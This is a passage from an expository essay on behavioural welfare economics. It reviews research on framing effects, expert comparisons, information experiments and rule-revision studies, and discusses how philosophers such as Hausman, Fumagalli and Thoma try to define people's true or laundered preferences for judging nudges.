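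Suppose the traveller instead takes the first good-enough hotel on a list, like Salant and Rubinstein's phone shopper, and both A and C are good enough. Reordering the list will never reveal which of the two the traveller prefers, so the analyst cannot know which to list first.

Benkert and Netzer trace the difficulty to a property they call frame cancellation. Write d(p, f) for the ranking that a person with preference p appears to have under framing f. Frame cancellation means that, for any two framings f1 and f2:

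d(d(p, f1), f2) = d(p, f2)

Someone whose true preference was the distorted ranking produced by f1 would behave under f2 exactly as the original person does. The analyst can never tell these two people apart, and a framing that is best for one may be worse for the other. When the property holds, no amount of data can rule out any framing as inferior. It holds for the traveller who takes the first good-enough hotel and for someone who always accepts the default when there are two options. This is why Goldin and Reck had to estimate what default-followers prefer from other people's choices.

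Even when a preference is identifiable, finding it may take many observations. Two or three framings are always enough to find the best first page for the traveller who searches page by page. But in other models, the number needed can be one less than the number of possible rankings, which is 23 framings for four options and 3,628,799 for ten.

The analyst also needs the right model. Two models can fit the same choices perfectly but imply opposite preferences, even if each would identify the preference if the analyst were sure it was correct. Netzer said in a University of Zurich news item about the article that economics, psychology and neuroscience could not yet explain decision-making well enough to judge nudges conclusively.

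### One person under several framings

Records of a group's choices can at least rule out some accounts of how its members choose. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) consider shoppers who each give every product a fixed value, plus a fixed bonus if the shop promotes it. In one of their examples, 70% of shoppers buy product A when the shop promotes nothing, and 45% do when it promotes only B or only C. Promoting either one alone draws away 25% of shoppers, so if all shoppers chose this way, promoting both would draw away at most 50% and leave A with at least 20%. If only 10% still buy A, at least some shoppers do not choose this way.

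Group records are less informative about any particular person. At the invented firm, an employee who signs up under opt-in has gone against the default, so under the four assumptions they must prefer to enrol. But 70 in every 100 employees do not sign up, of whom 20 would have left the plan under opt-out and 50 would have stayed in it. A manager cannot tell from a blank form which of these groups an employee belongs to. If the firm uses only the opt-in form, it cannot even estimate the size of either group.

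The obvious solution is to give the same person both forms. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that comparing different groups alone cannot accurately measure even the extent of framing effects on moral judgements. In the invented pension figures, for example, the gap between 30% and 80% means that at least half the employees would change their choice with the form, but as many as 90% might if some switch in the opposite direction.

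People who are asked twice may remember their first answer and stick to it. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, first gave each of 365 Princeton students one version of some well-known framing problems. In one problem, 27% of those who read survival rates chose radiation over surgery for cancer, compared with 51% of those who read death rates. Students who said they enjoyed hard thinking were generally just as susceptible to framing as the others, and asking students to justify their answers did not reduce the effects.

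In a second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave each student both versions. Students who enjoyed thinking were again no less susceptible to the first version they saw, but their two answers agreed more often. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that thoughtful people are better at noticing that they ought to be consistent. If so, a student who reads the survival rates first and chooses surgery may recognise the question when the death rates appear and choose surgery again. If the death rates had come first, the same student might have chosen radiation twice. An analyst would record consistent choices in both cases, but the preference they indicated would depend on which version came first.

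An analyst can use the group figures to detect this. In the cancer problem, the share choosing radiation differed by 24 percentage points, so at least 24% of such students would change their answer if they answered each version without having seen the other. If an analyst gave similar students both versions and only 10% changed, the first question must have affected the second answer of at least 14%. The analyst could also show half the students the survival rates first and the other half the death rates first, then check whether the consistent answers favoured radiation more often in one half. Neither check identifies which students carried their first answer over, so when a student chooses surgery twice, the analyst still has to judge whether the second answer is new evidence or was carried over from the first.

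## Tests that compare knowledge and cognitive ability, 1974 to 2022

When a person answers differently under two framings, the difference does not show which answer to trust. Hausman's other comparisons vary how much people know or how well they can think, which gives a reason to favour one answer. But informed people may choose differently from everyone else simply because they want different things, and the analyst has to rule that out.

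### Pharmacists and painkillers

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS sold 100 Bayer aspirin tablets for $6.29 and 100 of its own, with the same dose and active ingredient, for $1.99. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) studied whether people who pay the higher price are making a mistake. They used records from American households that scanned their shopping between 2004 and 2011, and surveyed the same households about their jobs and their knowledge of headache remedies. Pharmacists identified the active ingredients of well-known brands 89% of the time, compared with 59% for the average respondent.

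National brands made up 26% of the headache remedies that households bought, but only about 9% when the main shopper was a pharmacist. Shoppers who knew more ingredients also bought fewer national brands, but that could be because thrifty people read labels. Occupation is better evidence that knowledge affects what people buy, because thrift is unlikely to influence who becomes a pharmacist.

To turn this difference into a claim about mistakes, let V be the extra value that a national brand has for a household, b the household's misjudgement of that value, and p the extra price. The household buys the national brand if:

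V + b ≥ p

Bronnenberg and colleagues assume that b is zero for experts and that V is the same for experts and everyone else (the same-tastes assumption). Under these assumptions, if experts buy fewer national brands at the same prices, other shoppers must be overestimating what those brands are worth.

Suppose a shopper pays the extra $4.30 for Bayer because she thinks it is worth $5 more to her than the CVS tablets. If V, the extra value to her, is really $1, she loses $3.30. If V really is $5, perhaps because she finds the familiar box reassuring, she gains 70 cents. She buys Bayer in both cases, and an analyst can use a pharmacist's purchase to infer which case is hers only if the pharmacist would value the box as she does.

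The researchers did a good deal to make the assumption plausible. They compared products that matched on every recorded feature except brand and pack size and were bought in the same chain, area and quarter. They also adjusted for shoppers' income and other characteristics. Pharmacists and physicians were still 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy the store brand. Nurses bought more store-brand remedies than lawyers, although lawyers have more schooling. The pattern also held among people who were not working, so free samples at work are unlikely to explain it.

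Among shoppers who could name every active ingredient and firmly believed that store brands were just as safe, a medical job made little difference to what they bought. This was the most persuasive check, because if pharmacists had unusual tastes, they should have differed from other shoppers who knew and believed the same things. Expertise also mostly affected purchases in the expert's own field, since health workers were no more likely than others to buy store-brand salt or sugar. Chefs were an exception, because they bought more store-brand painkillers as well as more store-brand salt. The researchers suggest that some of the chefs' knowledge may apply to painkillers too, but chefs may just be less impressed by brands.

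The assumption fails where knowledge changes what a product does for someone. Brand names can have placebo effects, so a person who believes Bayer works better may get more relief from it. Telling that person the facts could remove both the belief and the extra relief. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot account for this. Harsanyi's definition has the same problem, because it asks what people would prefer if they knew all the relevant facts, and knowing them would change the experiences the shopper is choosing between.

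Comparing shoppers with experts does not always reveal a mistake. Chefs bought store brands for 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 categories of food and drink, chefs were on average only 2% less likely to buy a national brand, so for most groceries they pay for brands about as readily as other shoppers.

### Light bulbs before and after information

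An analyst who observes the same person before and after they learn something does not have to assume that different people share the same tastes. Allcott and Taubinsky did this with light bulbs in *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy* (2015). Compact fluorescent bulbs use about a quarter of the electricity of incandescent bulbs and last much longer, but in 2010 they were in only 28% of the American sockets that could take them.

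The 1,533 participants in the online experiment came from a panel built to represent the American population. Each received $10 to spend and chose between one fluorescent bulb and a pack of four incandescents at 15 different pairs of prices. They then read two screens of information and made the 15 choices again. The researchers carried out one of the choices, so participants received the bulbs they had chosen in it and kept the remaining money.

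The treatment group read that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a fluorescent bulb, and had to type in the difference. Some also read that fluorescent bulbs contain mercury and take time to warm up. A control group read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings, which gave them no reason to favour either kind.

Before reading anything, participants would on average pay $2.90 more for the fluorescent bulb than for the incandescents. The cost information raised that difference by $2.30. When the two packages had the same price, 77% of the treatment group chose the fluorescent bulb, 12 percentage points more than in the control group.

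People's wish to stick to an earlier answer complicates repeated tests of framing. It does not seem to have mattered here, because the choices of participants who chose only after reading matched those of participants who chose both before and after.

The same-tastes assumption now applies to one person at two times. Allcott and Taubinsky call the information a pure nudge if it makes people fully informed and attentive without changing anything else about how they choose. If the information was a pure nudge, each participant's second valuation is their V, and the change between rounds is the bias that the information removed. They describe the assumption that it was a pure nudge as "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach".

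The information affected participants about as much when they also read about mercury and slow warm-up, which gave them less reason to think they were supposed to prefer fluorescent bulbs. This is some evidence that they weren't just choosing what they thought the researchers wanted. A harder problem is that the screen framed the facts it presented, combining eight years of savings, worth about $5 a year, into a single sum of $40. Someone who already knew about the $5 might be more impressed by the $40, just as Norma might value an investment differently when told its final payout. Allcott and Taubinsky accept that people may underweight small, scattered payments and that their screen might not correct this. Combining the payments might also lead people to give them too much weight.

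The experiment shows why it matters to follow individuals and not only market shares. Near equal prices, cutting the price of the fluorescent bulb by $1 raised its share by about 10 percentage points. The information raised it by 12 points at equal prices and by 7 points when the bulb was $1 cheaper. An analyst with only these shares would conclude that the information was worth as much as a price cut of about 94 cents. But people who had been close to switching at those prices raised their valuations of the bulb by an average of $2.11. The figures differ because the bias varied in size from person to person, and the shares reflect only whether people switched, not how far their valuations moved.

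At equal prices, 23% of the informed participants still chose incandescents, and some would have paid much more for them. If the pure nudge assumption holds, these people were not confused about costs, and a ban on incandescents would harm them. Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that mistakes about energy costs could justify a subsidy of about $3 for a fluorescent bulb, but not, by themselves, a ban.

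In a second experiment, they gave similar information to shoppers in a large home improvement store. The information had no statistically significant effect on which bulbs people bought, and an increase of more than about 5 percentage points was unlikely. Shoppers may already have known the facts from labels and displays, which would have left little bias to remove. They may also have been too busy to take the information in. In that case a bias may have remained, and their purchases cannot be treated as evidence of their laundered preferences.

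### Test scores, risk and patience

Information about aspirin or electricity corrects a plainly false belief or supplies a missing one. Poor reasoning is harder to identify, and one way to look for it is to see whether people who do well on tests make different choices. Benjamin, Brown and Shapiro (2012, published 2013) did this in *Who is “Behavioral”?* at a secondary school in Santiago, Chile, where most of the students had been together since kindergarten.

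In the first study, 92 final-year students chose between 250 pesos (then worth about 40 cents) for certain and an even chance of winning a larger amount or nothing. They also chose between 500 pesos immediately and another amount a week later. The researchers counted a choice as correct if it had the higher average payout or, in the choices between now and later, if it gave the larger sum.

This standard comes from the theory of rational choice. When the stakes are 40 cents, an extra peso is worth practically the same to a student who wins as to one who loses, so expected utility theory gives no reason to accept a lower average payoff to avoid risk. Impatience over a week is also hard to reconcile with the theory. A student who prefers 500 pesos now to 550 in a week, and discounts every later week at the same rate, would also prefer 500 pesos now to 70,000 in a year.

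Only 11% of students made the correct choice in all five gambles about gains, and 28% did so in all six choices about waiting. A student whose maths score was one standard deviation higher was about 6 percentage points more likely to get all five gambles right, and 9 points more likely to make the patient choice all six times. In the second study, with 81 students, the link between maths scores and patience was just as strong, but the link with risk was weaker and no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for parents' schooling, income and cars made little difference to the result for patience.

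Only 5 of the 81 students made any mistake when asked directly to compare the same average payouts, so inability to do the sums does not explain the results. Able students may have been more likely to do the sums without prompting, or to treat each bet as one of thousands of small risks they would face in life.

Careless answers could account for some of the link with risk. In the first study, the gamble had the higher average payout in four of the five questions, so a student who ticked boxes at random would have looked risk-averse. About a quarter of the students gave answers that no fixed attitude to risk would produce, and leaving them out tended to weaken the link between maths scores and risk. If carelessness is the reason, the less able students were making random errors, and a cautious student might still be cautious after laundering. Carelessness explains the results on patience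 less well, because 87 of the 92 students gave consistent answers about waiting.

Patience might instead lead to higher measured ability. Patient children may study more and so score higher, as earlier research on self-control in preschool children suggests. In that case, an impatient student with low marks has a different preference rather than a defect in reasoning, and an analyst who corrected it would be replacing that student's preference with a classmate's. Benjamin and colleagues checked whether maths grades at elementary school predicted patience years later. The grades predicted patience in the first study but not in the second, and even a clear result would have left it uncertain which caused the other.

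To vary how well the same students could think, a third study required its 37 participants to remember a seven-digit number during some of the tasks. This made them more cautious on one of two measures of risk but had no detectable effect on patience. It also did not consistently lower their scores on a maths quiz, so the memory task may have been too easy to test the idea properly.

Benjamin and colleagues also had students repeat earlier questions and write down a reason for each answer. Among the 20 students they could compare, the average number of patient choices rose from 4.25 to 5.05 out of six. Lasting differences in taste cannot explain the rise, because the same students answered both times, but practice might, because the reasons always came second. Thinking of reasons may also favour answers that are easy to defend, since "it is more money" is easier to put into words than whatever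 made 500 pesos today attractive. The researchers adapted the exercise from a 1991 article by Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler on how introspection "can reduce the quality of preferences and decisions".

### The argument from more able reasoners

In the late 1990s, Benjamin and colleagues note, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that people with greater cognitive skills were less prone to several biases in hypothetical problems, including responding differently when the same outcome is described as a gain rather than a loss. Stanovich and West argued from such results that when theorists disagree about which answer to a problem is correct, the answer that becomes more common as ability rises is probably the right one. They reasoned that able people are more likely to understand the problem, and that understanding it should lead people towards the right answer.

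If the argument worked for preferences, it would supply the standard of correct reasoning that Infante and colleagues say laundering lacks. An analyst would only need to record whether people with higher test scores more often choose a certain 250 pesos or an uncertain 700, and would not need a theory of how to weigh the two.

The argument is convincing for problems with a solution that anyone can check. It is harder to apply to preferences, because an answer can become more common as ability rises and still be a minority choice among the most able people. In a pilot study at Harvard, Benjamin and colleagues found that only 36% of students with a perfect score on the maths section of the SAT, the American university entrance test, always chose the higher average payout. Ignoring small risks is correct if the standard is how choices change with ability, but caution is correct if the standard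 is what most of the best reasoners choose. The argument relies on the first standard, without a clear reason to prefer it when so many excellent reasoners choose differently.

It also needs a measure of ability that does not favour people inclined to give the disputed answer. People do better on maths tests when they reduce a problem to its numbers and ignore how they feel about it. A person with that habit will tend to take the higher average payout, whether or not feelings about risk are a good reason to turn it down.

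Not every link between choices and cognitive ability could be evidence of a mistake. The Chilean students in the second study also decided how much of 200 pesos to give to an anonymous classmate. Benjamin and colleagues expected no particular pattern, because neither keeping the money nor sharing it is an error, and they found no clear link with test scores. If the students with the highest scores had kept more, few people would have concluded that generosity was a failure of reasoning. An analyst who treats a link with ability as evidence of a mistake must therefore already have decided that the choice can be mistaken, which is a large part of what is in dispute for risk and patience.

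### Explaining the rule

An analyst can explain a principle to someone who has broken it and see whether they change their mind, instead of comparing able people with others. The Allais choices suit this test because the principle is simple and intelligent people have disagreed about it since the 1950s. Many people choose a guaranteed $500,000 over a gamble that is almost sure to pay at least as much, but choose the riskier of two gambles when both will probably pay nothing. Savage first chose this way too, then changed his mind by ignoring the lottery tickets that paid the same under either option. He called the rule behind this the sure-thing principle.

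Maurice Allais, the French economist who devised the choices, thought it reasonable to break the principle. Getting nothing is worse for someone who has just turned down a guaranteed $500,000 than for someone who was probably going to get nothing anyway.

In 1974 Slovic and Amos Tversky asked 29 people to make choices that tested the principle. Those who broke it then read an argument for it, and those who followed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the principle was still the most common pattern, so it does not seem to be a mistake that people correct once someone points it out. But the sample was very small and the money was imaginary.

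Researchers in Germany have since repeated the experiment with 147 people and real payments. Before reading an argument, 60 participants broke the principle, and afterwards 61 did. The total hides a great deal of movement:

| First choices | Argument they read | Moved to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 60 broke the principle | Savage's, for following it | 32 (53%) |
| 87 followed the principle | Allais's, for breaking it | 33 (38%) |

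More than half of those who broke the principle switched after reading Savage's argument, and a smaller share, over a third, of those who followed it switched after reading Allais's. If the researchers had given everybody the same argument, they could have reported that people corrected a mistake, in Savage's case, or came to see that they had been too rigid, in Allais's. Some of those who switched in either direction may have had no firm view and simply chosen differently the second time. Everyone read an argument, so the experiment cannot show how many would have switched without one.

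A change of mind after hearing one side is weak evidence of a laundered preference. An analyst would learn more by giving the same person both arguments, in either order, and counting only conclusions that did not depend on which argument came last.

The Allais pattern also may not be a settled taste that argument could defend. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010), in *Allais Paradoxes Can be Reversed by Presenting Choices in Canonical Split Form*, found that a different layout can reverse the pattern. Split form lists matching chances separately, so that a 90% chance of nothing might appear as an 89% chance and a 1% chance of nothing. The odds and prizes are unchanged, so this is a pure framing effect. It counts against treating the usual choices as a considered preference for certainty. It also counts against treating Savage's change of mind as a neutral correction, because he reached it by laying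 out the gambles ticket by ticket, which splits the chances in much the same way.

### Revising choices that break a rule

Slovic and Tversky chose the arguments that their participants read. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead confronted people with rules those people had endorsed. Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a choice that breaks a rule and that the person would not stand by after understanding the rule and what it implies.

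Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Participants first read simple rules, illustrated with coloured circles, and decided whether to let each rule make a choice for them or make it themselves. They then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, in questions the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Any decision at any stage could determine what they were paid.

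About 85% of participants endorsed each of six standard rules. To check that people were not just agreeing with whatever they read, the researchers also included a reversed version of each rule, such as choosing C over A if you prefer A to B and B to C. Only about 11% endorsed these. People who endorsed a rule did not follow it more often. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, and the difference was not significant.

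The last stage produced these results, leaving out a few cases in which people changed something but remained in conflict:

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left as it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when asked again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing a lottery you rejected should not change your choice | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
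| Replacing a part that both lotteries share should not matter | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both lotteries with the same third one should not matter (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with better chances of a high prize, however high you set the bar (dominance) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

People who resolved a conflict usually kept the rule and changed their choices. With the reversed rules they more often dropped the rule, so they were not simply deferring to whatever was written on the screen. This is good evidence that many inconsistent choices are mistakes by people's own standards, especially for the simplest rules. Infante and colleagues had asked what entitles an analyst to call a departure from standard theory an error, and many participants called their own departures errors,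 at least for transitivity.

The evidence is much weaker for independence, the rule at issue in the Allais choices. Participants changed their choices to fit it in only a third of conflicts and left nearly half alone. This does not mean they agreed with Allais, because they were just as likely to leave conflicts with dominance alone, and hardly anyone would prefer worse odds of winning on reflection. Both rules involve mixtures of lotteries, which are hard to follow, and participants may also have grown tired. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, people left 33% of conflicts alone at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

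Nielsen and Rehbeck then ran a shorter online experiment on independence with 500 people. When participants' choices conflicted with the rule they had endorsed, they changed their choices in 31% of cases and dropped the rule in 24%. For the reversed rule, the figures were 31% and 22%. Online participants were therefore as willing to change their choices to fit a rule that makes no sense as to fit one that economists consider basic. Some probably understood neither rule, and an analyst who looked only at the revisions in favour of independence would have taken those revisions for corrected mistakes.

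The online participants also answered ten questions from tests of cognitive reflection, which have a tempting wrong answer that people can reject with a little thought. When their choices conflicted with the independence rule, people with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Those with above-average scores changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. On Stanovich and West's argument, the high scorers should have favoured the rule more. They may have been more confident in their choices, or better able to see what the rule would commit them to.

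Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised decisions as closer to what people want to express, because participants had more information when they made them. That seems right, but the experiment was not designed to show what the revised preferences were. A person can satisfy independence by being consistently cautious or by consistently taking risks, as in the Allais choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck also picked questions likely to cause conflicts, so they drew no conclusions about whether revision makes people more or less cautious.

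One participant said afterwards that the choices conflicting with the rule "were the ones that troubled me most to choose", and changed them all to follow the rule. Someone this unsure may have had no preference before and used the rule to form one, as Slovic's account of constructed preferences would predict.

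## Hausman's change of mind and the accounts that followed, 2021 to 2026

Hausman's *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, published online in 2022 and in print in 2025, starts from the finding that people often make up their preferences as they choose, though within limits. Hausman imagines Maryanne, a longtime vegetarian who won't suddenly order a steak. But in a Chinese restaurant where she doesn't know the vegetarian dishes, she ranks them on the spot, and might rank them differently in other company or if the menu used a different font.

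In 2016 Hausman denied that Sunstein and Thaler's position required an inner rational agent. He now accepts, in a footnote, that Infante and colleagues were right that it does. Sunstein and Thaler promise to make people better off by their own judgement. But if people's preferences determine what they choose, their choices are already the best available by those preferences. A nudge could improve on those choices only by the standard of a second ranking, which people hold but do not act on. Hausman thinks behavioural economics gives good reason to doubt that such rankings exist.

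### Gertrude and Mary

Hausman uses two cases to separate the mistakes that laundering can correct from those it cannot. In *Hamlet*, Gertrude drinks wine without knowing it is poisoned. She preferred some wine to none, but she did not prefer to poison herself, so drinking it was a mistake by her own preferences, and nobody has to ask which of them is the true one. Hausman adds in a footnote that she might know about the poison and drink the wine to protect her son. She would then have no false belief to correct, so the analyst has to find out what she knew.

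Mary, a borderline diabetic on a diet, takes a second helping of chocolate mousse at a dinner party on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning she feels sluggish and wishes she had more self-control. She knew when she ate the mousse what was in it and what it might do to her. On the usual economic account, everything that moves a person to choose works through beliefs and preferences, so on Tuesday night she preferred to eat it. By Wednesday she has a different preference, but that does not make the earlier one a mistake, just as Hausman makes no mistake in wanting toast on some mornings and cereal on others.

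In 2016 Hausman had inferred from Joe's regret about eating cake that Joe had a laundered preference for fruit, but he does not draw the same inference about Mary. She may feel that ranking abstinence first expresses who she really is, but she could be wrong. She might be someone who wavers, often indulging and then feeling guilty, or a lover of good food who has not yet shaken off an austere upbringing. Officials cannot know which description is true. Hausman's more serious objection is that when people construct their preferences as they go, economists who claim to be tidying up a ranking are "inventing a preference ordering where none exists".

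This objection is much weaker for Mary than for a customer who takes whatever dessert is at the front and has no opinion about desserts then or later. Hausman considers the possibility that Mary believed on both Tuesday night and Wednesday morning that she would do better to leave the mousse alone. If so, her judgement is the same in both settings, and even Sugden makes an exception for such failures of self-control. To check, an analyst would have to ask her at the table, because her regret on Wednesday does not establish what she thought on Tuesday.

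Hausman still accepts laundering for false beliefs, and applies it to people who refused COVID-19 vaccines because they were misinformed. Even here, the analyst must check that the choice was a mistake. Sugden points out that Bernheim's definition of a mistaken choice requires the analyst to know how the person was describing the options to themselves, and to find a setting in which the person has the right description and picks something else. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, gives an easy example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who passes over a mince pie because she does not know that it is free of meat. Someone can tell her and see whether she takes it. A person who refuses a vaccine may have a false belief about it and also hate needles. If they still refuse after learning the truth, their choice did not depend on the false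 belief.

### Rules of thumb in place of laundering

Hausman still wanted to defend some nudges, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. He could not appeal to what the employees judge best, because the default may shape that judgement. An employee whose firm enrols her may be pleased to be saving, but she might have been just as pleased with the extra pay if the firm had left her out. Sunstein responded in 2018 that the aim is welfare, and that people's own judgements are a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has increased it. Hausman agrees, but he points out that Sunstein can then no longer leave it entirely to people to judge what is good for them.

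Hausman proposes to answer that question with generalizations about what usually makes people better off. His case for displaying fruit more prominently than mousse rests on three:

- Fruit is the healthier dessert.
- It is good to be healthier.
- Eating mousse instead of fruit has no other generally important benefit.

By this standard, Mary's second helping was a mistake because it was likely to harm her, whatever she truly preferred. Hausman likewise thinks the words "Look right" on London street corners are justified if they prevent accidents. Nearly every pedestrian has a laundered preference not to step into the road while looking the wrong way, but officials don't need to appeal to it. He would not base coercive policies on generalizations like these, since they have exceptions and few researchers have tested them rigorously. He thinks they are good enough for nudges, which people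 can easily resist.

The generalization about other benefits is the easiest to dispute. Mousse gives pleasure, and the version of Joe who likes his life best with some cake would call that pleasure important. Sugden asked Hausman how such generalizations could justify a policy without an account of what well-being consists in. Hausman admits that relying on them avoids the hard questions. Avoiding those questions does little harm when the issue is whether a borderline diabetic should have more mousse, but it matters more for pensions, where Hausman accepts that someone who joins a plan by default may later be unable to afford something important to them.

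A generalization can also be true of most people but false of most of the people a nudge affects. Suppose fruit is the better dessert for 900 of a cafeteria's 1,000 customers, and moving it to the front leads 150 customers to take fruit instead of cake. Anywhere from none to all of the 100 exceptions could be among those 150. If all of them are, the nudge harms two-thirds of the people it influences. Hausman's reply that anyone who wants cake can still have it does not settle the matter, because these 150 customers are the ones who stopped taking it. Goldin similarly argued that a default should depend on the preferences of the people who follow it.

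Analysts have no generalization for many questions, such as how much a mug is worth to a student or whether a driver should keep the full right to sue. To answer these, they have to return to preferences, which Hausman still recommends as indicators of well-being if economists use them cautiously.

### Coherence without an inner agent

Other philosophers have tried to save more of the original idea. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) describes one family of proposals as coherence-based. They draw on the idea of structural rationality, which the philosopher John Broome did much to develop. Structural rationality concerns how well a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, whatever process produced them. One of its requirements is roughly this:

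If you intend to achieve something, and you believe that doing so requires a certain step and that the step is up to you, you intend to take it.

On a coherence account, a person's laundered preferences are the ones they would have if they met all the coherence requirements but otherwise changed as little as possible. This definition does not refer to an inner reasoner. It does not even require the person to reason well, since a friend could point out the mismatches and suggest how to fix them.

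Joe, as Hausman first described him, cares about his health but takes the cake. There are two equally small ways to make him coherent:

| | Joe now | If he changes his choice | If he changes his aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intends to stay healthy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Believes this requires choosing fruit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Believes the choice is up to him | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intends to take | Cake | Fruit | Cake |

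Each repair changes only one attitude, but the two repairs leave Joe with opposite preferences. His other attitudes may favor one repair over the other. If he is training for a marathon, for instance, giving up on his health would conflict with that plan too. If his other attitudes don't settle the matter, a defender of the coherence account can appeal to general knowledge about welfare, such as that health is usually good for people. But if someone with fully coherent attitudes prefers cake, that preference outweighs the generalization about health under the account.

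But general knowledge about welfare is evidence only of which version of Joe would be better off, not of which version he is closer to. When the analyst uses it to break the tie, the resulting "laundered preference" is partly the analyst's judgement of what is good for Joe. In the mug case, the analyst lacks even this tie-breaker. A student who would demand $7.12 as a seller but settle for $3.12 as a chooser could become consistent by changing either figure, and no common knowledge about welfare favours one change over the other.

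Joe does not actually have these tidier preferences, so it is also unclear why satisfying them should do him any good. A defender of a coherence account can reply that preferences are evidence of welfare. If a more coherent Joe's preferences are a good guide to what is good for him, and the real Joe differs from him only in coherence, then those preferences should be a good guide to what is good for the real Joe too. This is plausible for fruit, which does much the same for Joe's body whatever his attitudes are, but less so for a career or a marriage, because how well those turn out may depend on the attitudes the analyst has changed.

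Fumagalli makes a related argument in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*. He defines informed preferences as those people can form with accurate information and careful judgement about their options. Because people can be more or less informed and consistent, he does not require the ideal conditions that Harsanyi described. As in his 2022 article, he does not need to assume an inner agent, because his conditions apply to the preferences themselves, not to the psychological process that produced them.

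Critics also object that analysts cannot reconstruct such preferences, because there are usually several ways to resolve a conflict. Fumagalli, who thinks serious inconsistency is rare, replies that analysts can work from the choices that fit together. Suppose a shopper chooses phone A over B, B over C and C over A, but chooses all three over D. No ranking fits the first three choices, yet the analyst can still put D last. Eye-tracking may also show whether the shopper looked at every phone, and factual questions can test whether they understood the prices. Fumagalli also cites Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding that people are willing to revise intransitive choices once they notice them.

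This is a good reply to the claim that a few inconsistencies make the exercise hopeless. It is less convincing for choices that depend on framing. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were much less willing to revise their choices to fit the independence axiom, and the study did not test whether sellers would lower their price for a mug. When valuations vary with the framing, Fumagalli himself recommends estimating an upper and a lower bound. These bounds are useful, but they do not identify the single set of true preferences Harsanyi had in mind.

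Fumagalli disagrees with Hausman about what the reconstructed preferences are for. He thinks satisfying them is what makes people better off, and he doubts that anyone can tell whether preferences are reliable evidence of welfare without a theory of welfare. His own view also faces this difficulty, because he has to specify how well informed and how consistent a preference must be before satisfying it counts as welfare. He accepts that the answer may vary from one choice to another.

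### Desires and commitments

Thoma poses a dilemma about laundered preferences. If they are real states of mind, then people whose choices are inconsistent must be acting against their own better judgement, which is hard to believe of those who make the usual Allais choices. If they are only what people would prefer in better conditions, they may have little to do with what people care about now. Thoma imagines someone who would lose all desire to read and learn if she already knew everything that is publicly known, which does not mean that a library card is worthless to her today.

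Thoma proposes looking at the desires from which people construct their preferences. A customer who wants a snack to be tasty, healthy and cheap combines these desires to form a preference among the snacks on offer. The choice is mistaken by the customer's own standards if another snack would satisfy the same desires better. This account allows for mistakes without assuming that the customer already had a ranking of snacks.

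It also explains why there may be no correct ranking to find. Suppose one snack is healthy and tasty but expensive, another is tasty and cheap but unhealthy, and another is cheap and healthy but bland. The customer's desires may be too vague to settle how much taste is worth in money or in health. If so, a customer who takes whichever snack is at eye level makes an acceptable trade-off each time, even though the choices are inconsistent. Thoma therefore rejects methods that always produce a complete ranking, and defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule because it leaves such options unranked. Thoma also wants strong evidence before an analyst excludes any choice as a mistake.

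Thoma acknowledges a weak point in this position, which is that economists should defer to people's ends, even unwise ones, while officials may correct people's judgement about the means. Some people defend deference as a way of respecting autonomy, but then it is not obvious why a person's opinion about how to get rich deserves less respect than the wish to be rich. Another difficulty is that desires, and not only choices, may shift with the setting. Hungry people may care less about health, for example. Bernheim and Rangel's rule still works in such cases because it uses only choices. But the desires then explain why the rule is reasonable without helping an analyst rank options that the rule leaves unranked.

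Some writers have looked for more stable attitudes. DesRoches (2020), in *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defines values-based preferences as those that fit a plan grounded in a value commitment. The commitment must be stable, and the person must feel it and regard it as a reason to act. If Mary's diet is a plan of this kind, her values-based preference is to leave the mousse alone, whatever she does on Tuesday night.

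In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2025) conditionally defend nudging in cases where the nudge itself can change what people prefer. They draw on psychological theories about motivation and about the gap between how people see themselves and who they want to be. They describe a learning process through which people form agentic preferences, which are more stable than ordinary preferences and closely tied to well-being. One of their examples is a staircase painted to look like a piano, which may get an employee who always takes the lift to use the stairs, and so help her act on an agentic preference she already has for walking more.

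These proposals work best for people with settled commitments. DesRoches accepts that values-based preferences do not cover every choice. Few students, for example, have a value commitment about mugs. An analyst also has to recognise the commitments people do have. Someone who constantly talks about walking more but never takes the stairs, however the stairs look, may just enjoy the idea. Dold himself notes in *Individual Agency in Behavioral Public Policy* that changing preferences cast doubt on whether analysts can detect what people truly prefer, and that some authors have therefore turned to measures meant to strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves.

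### The analyst's own standard

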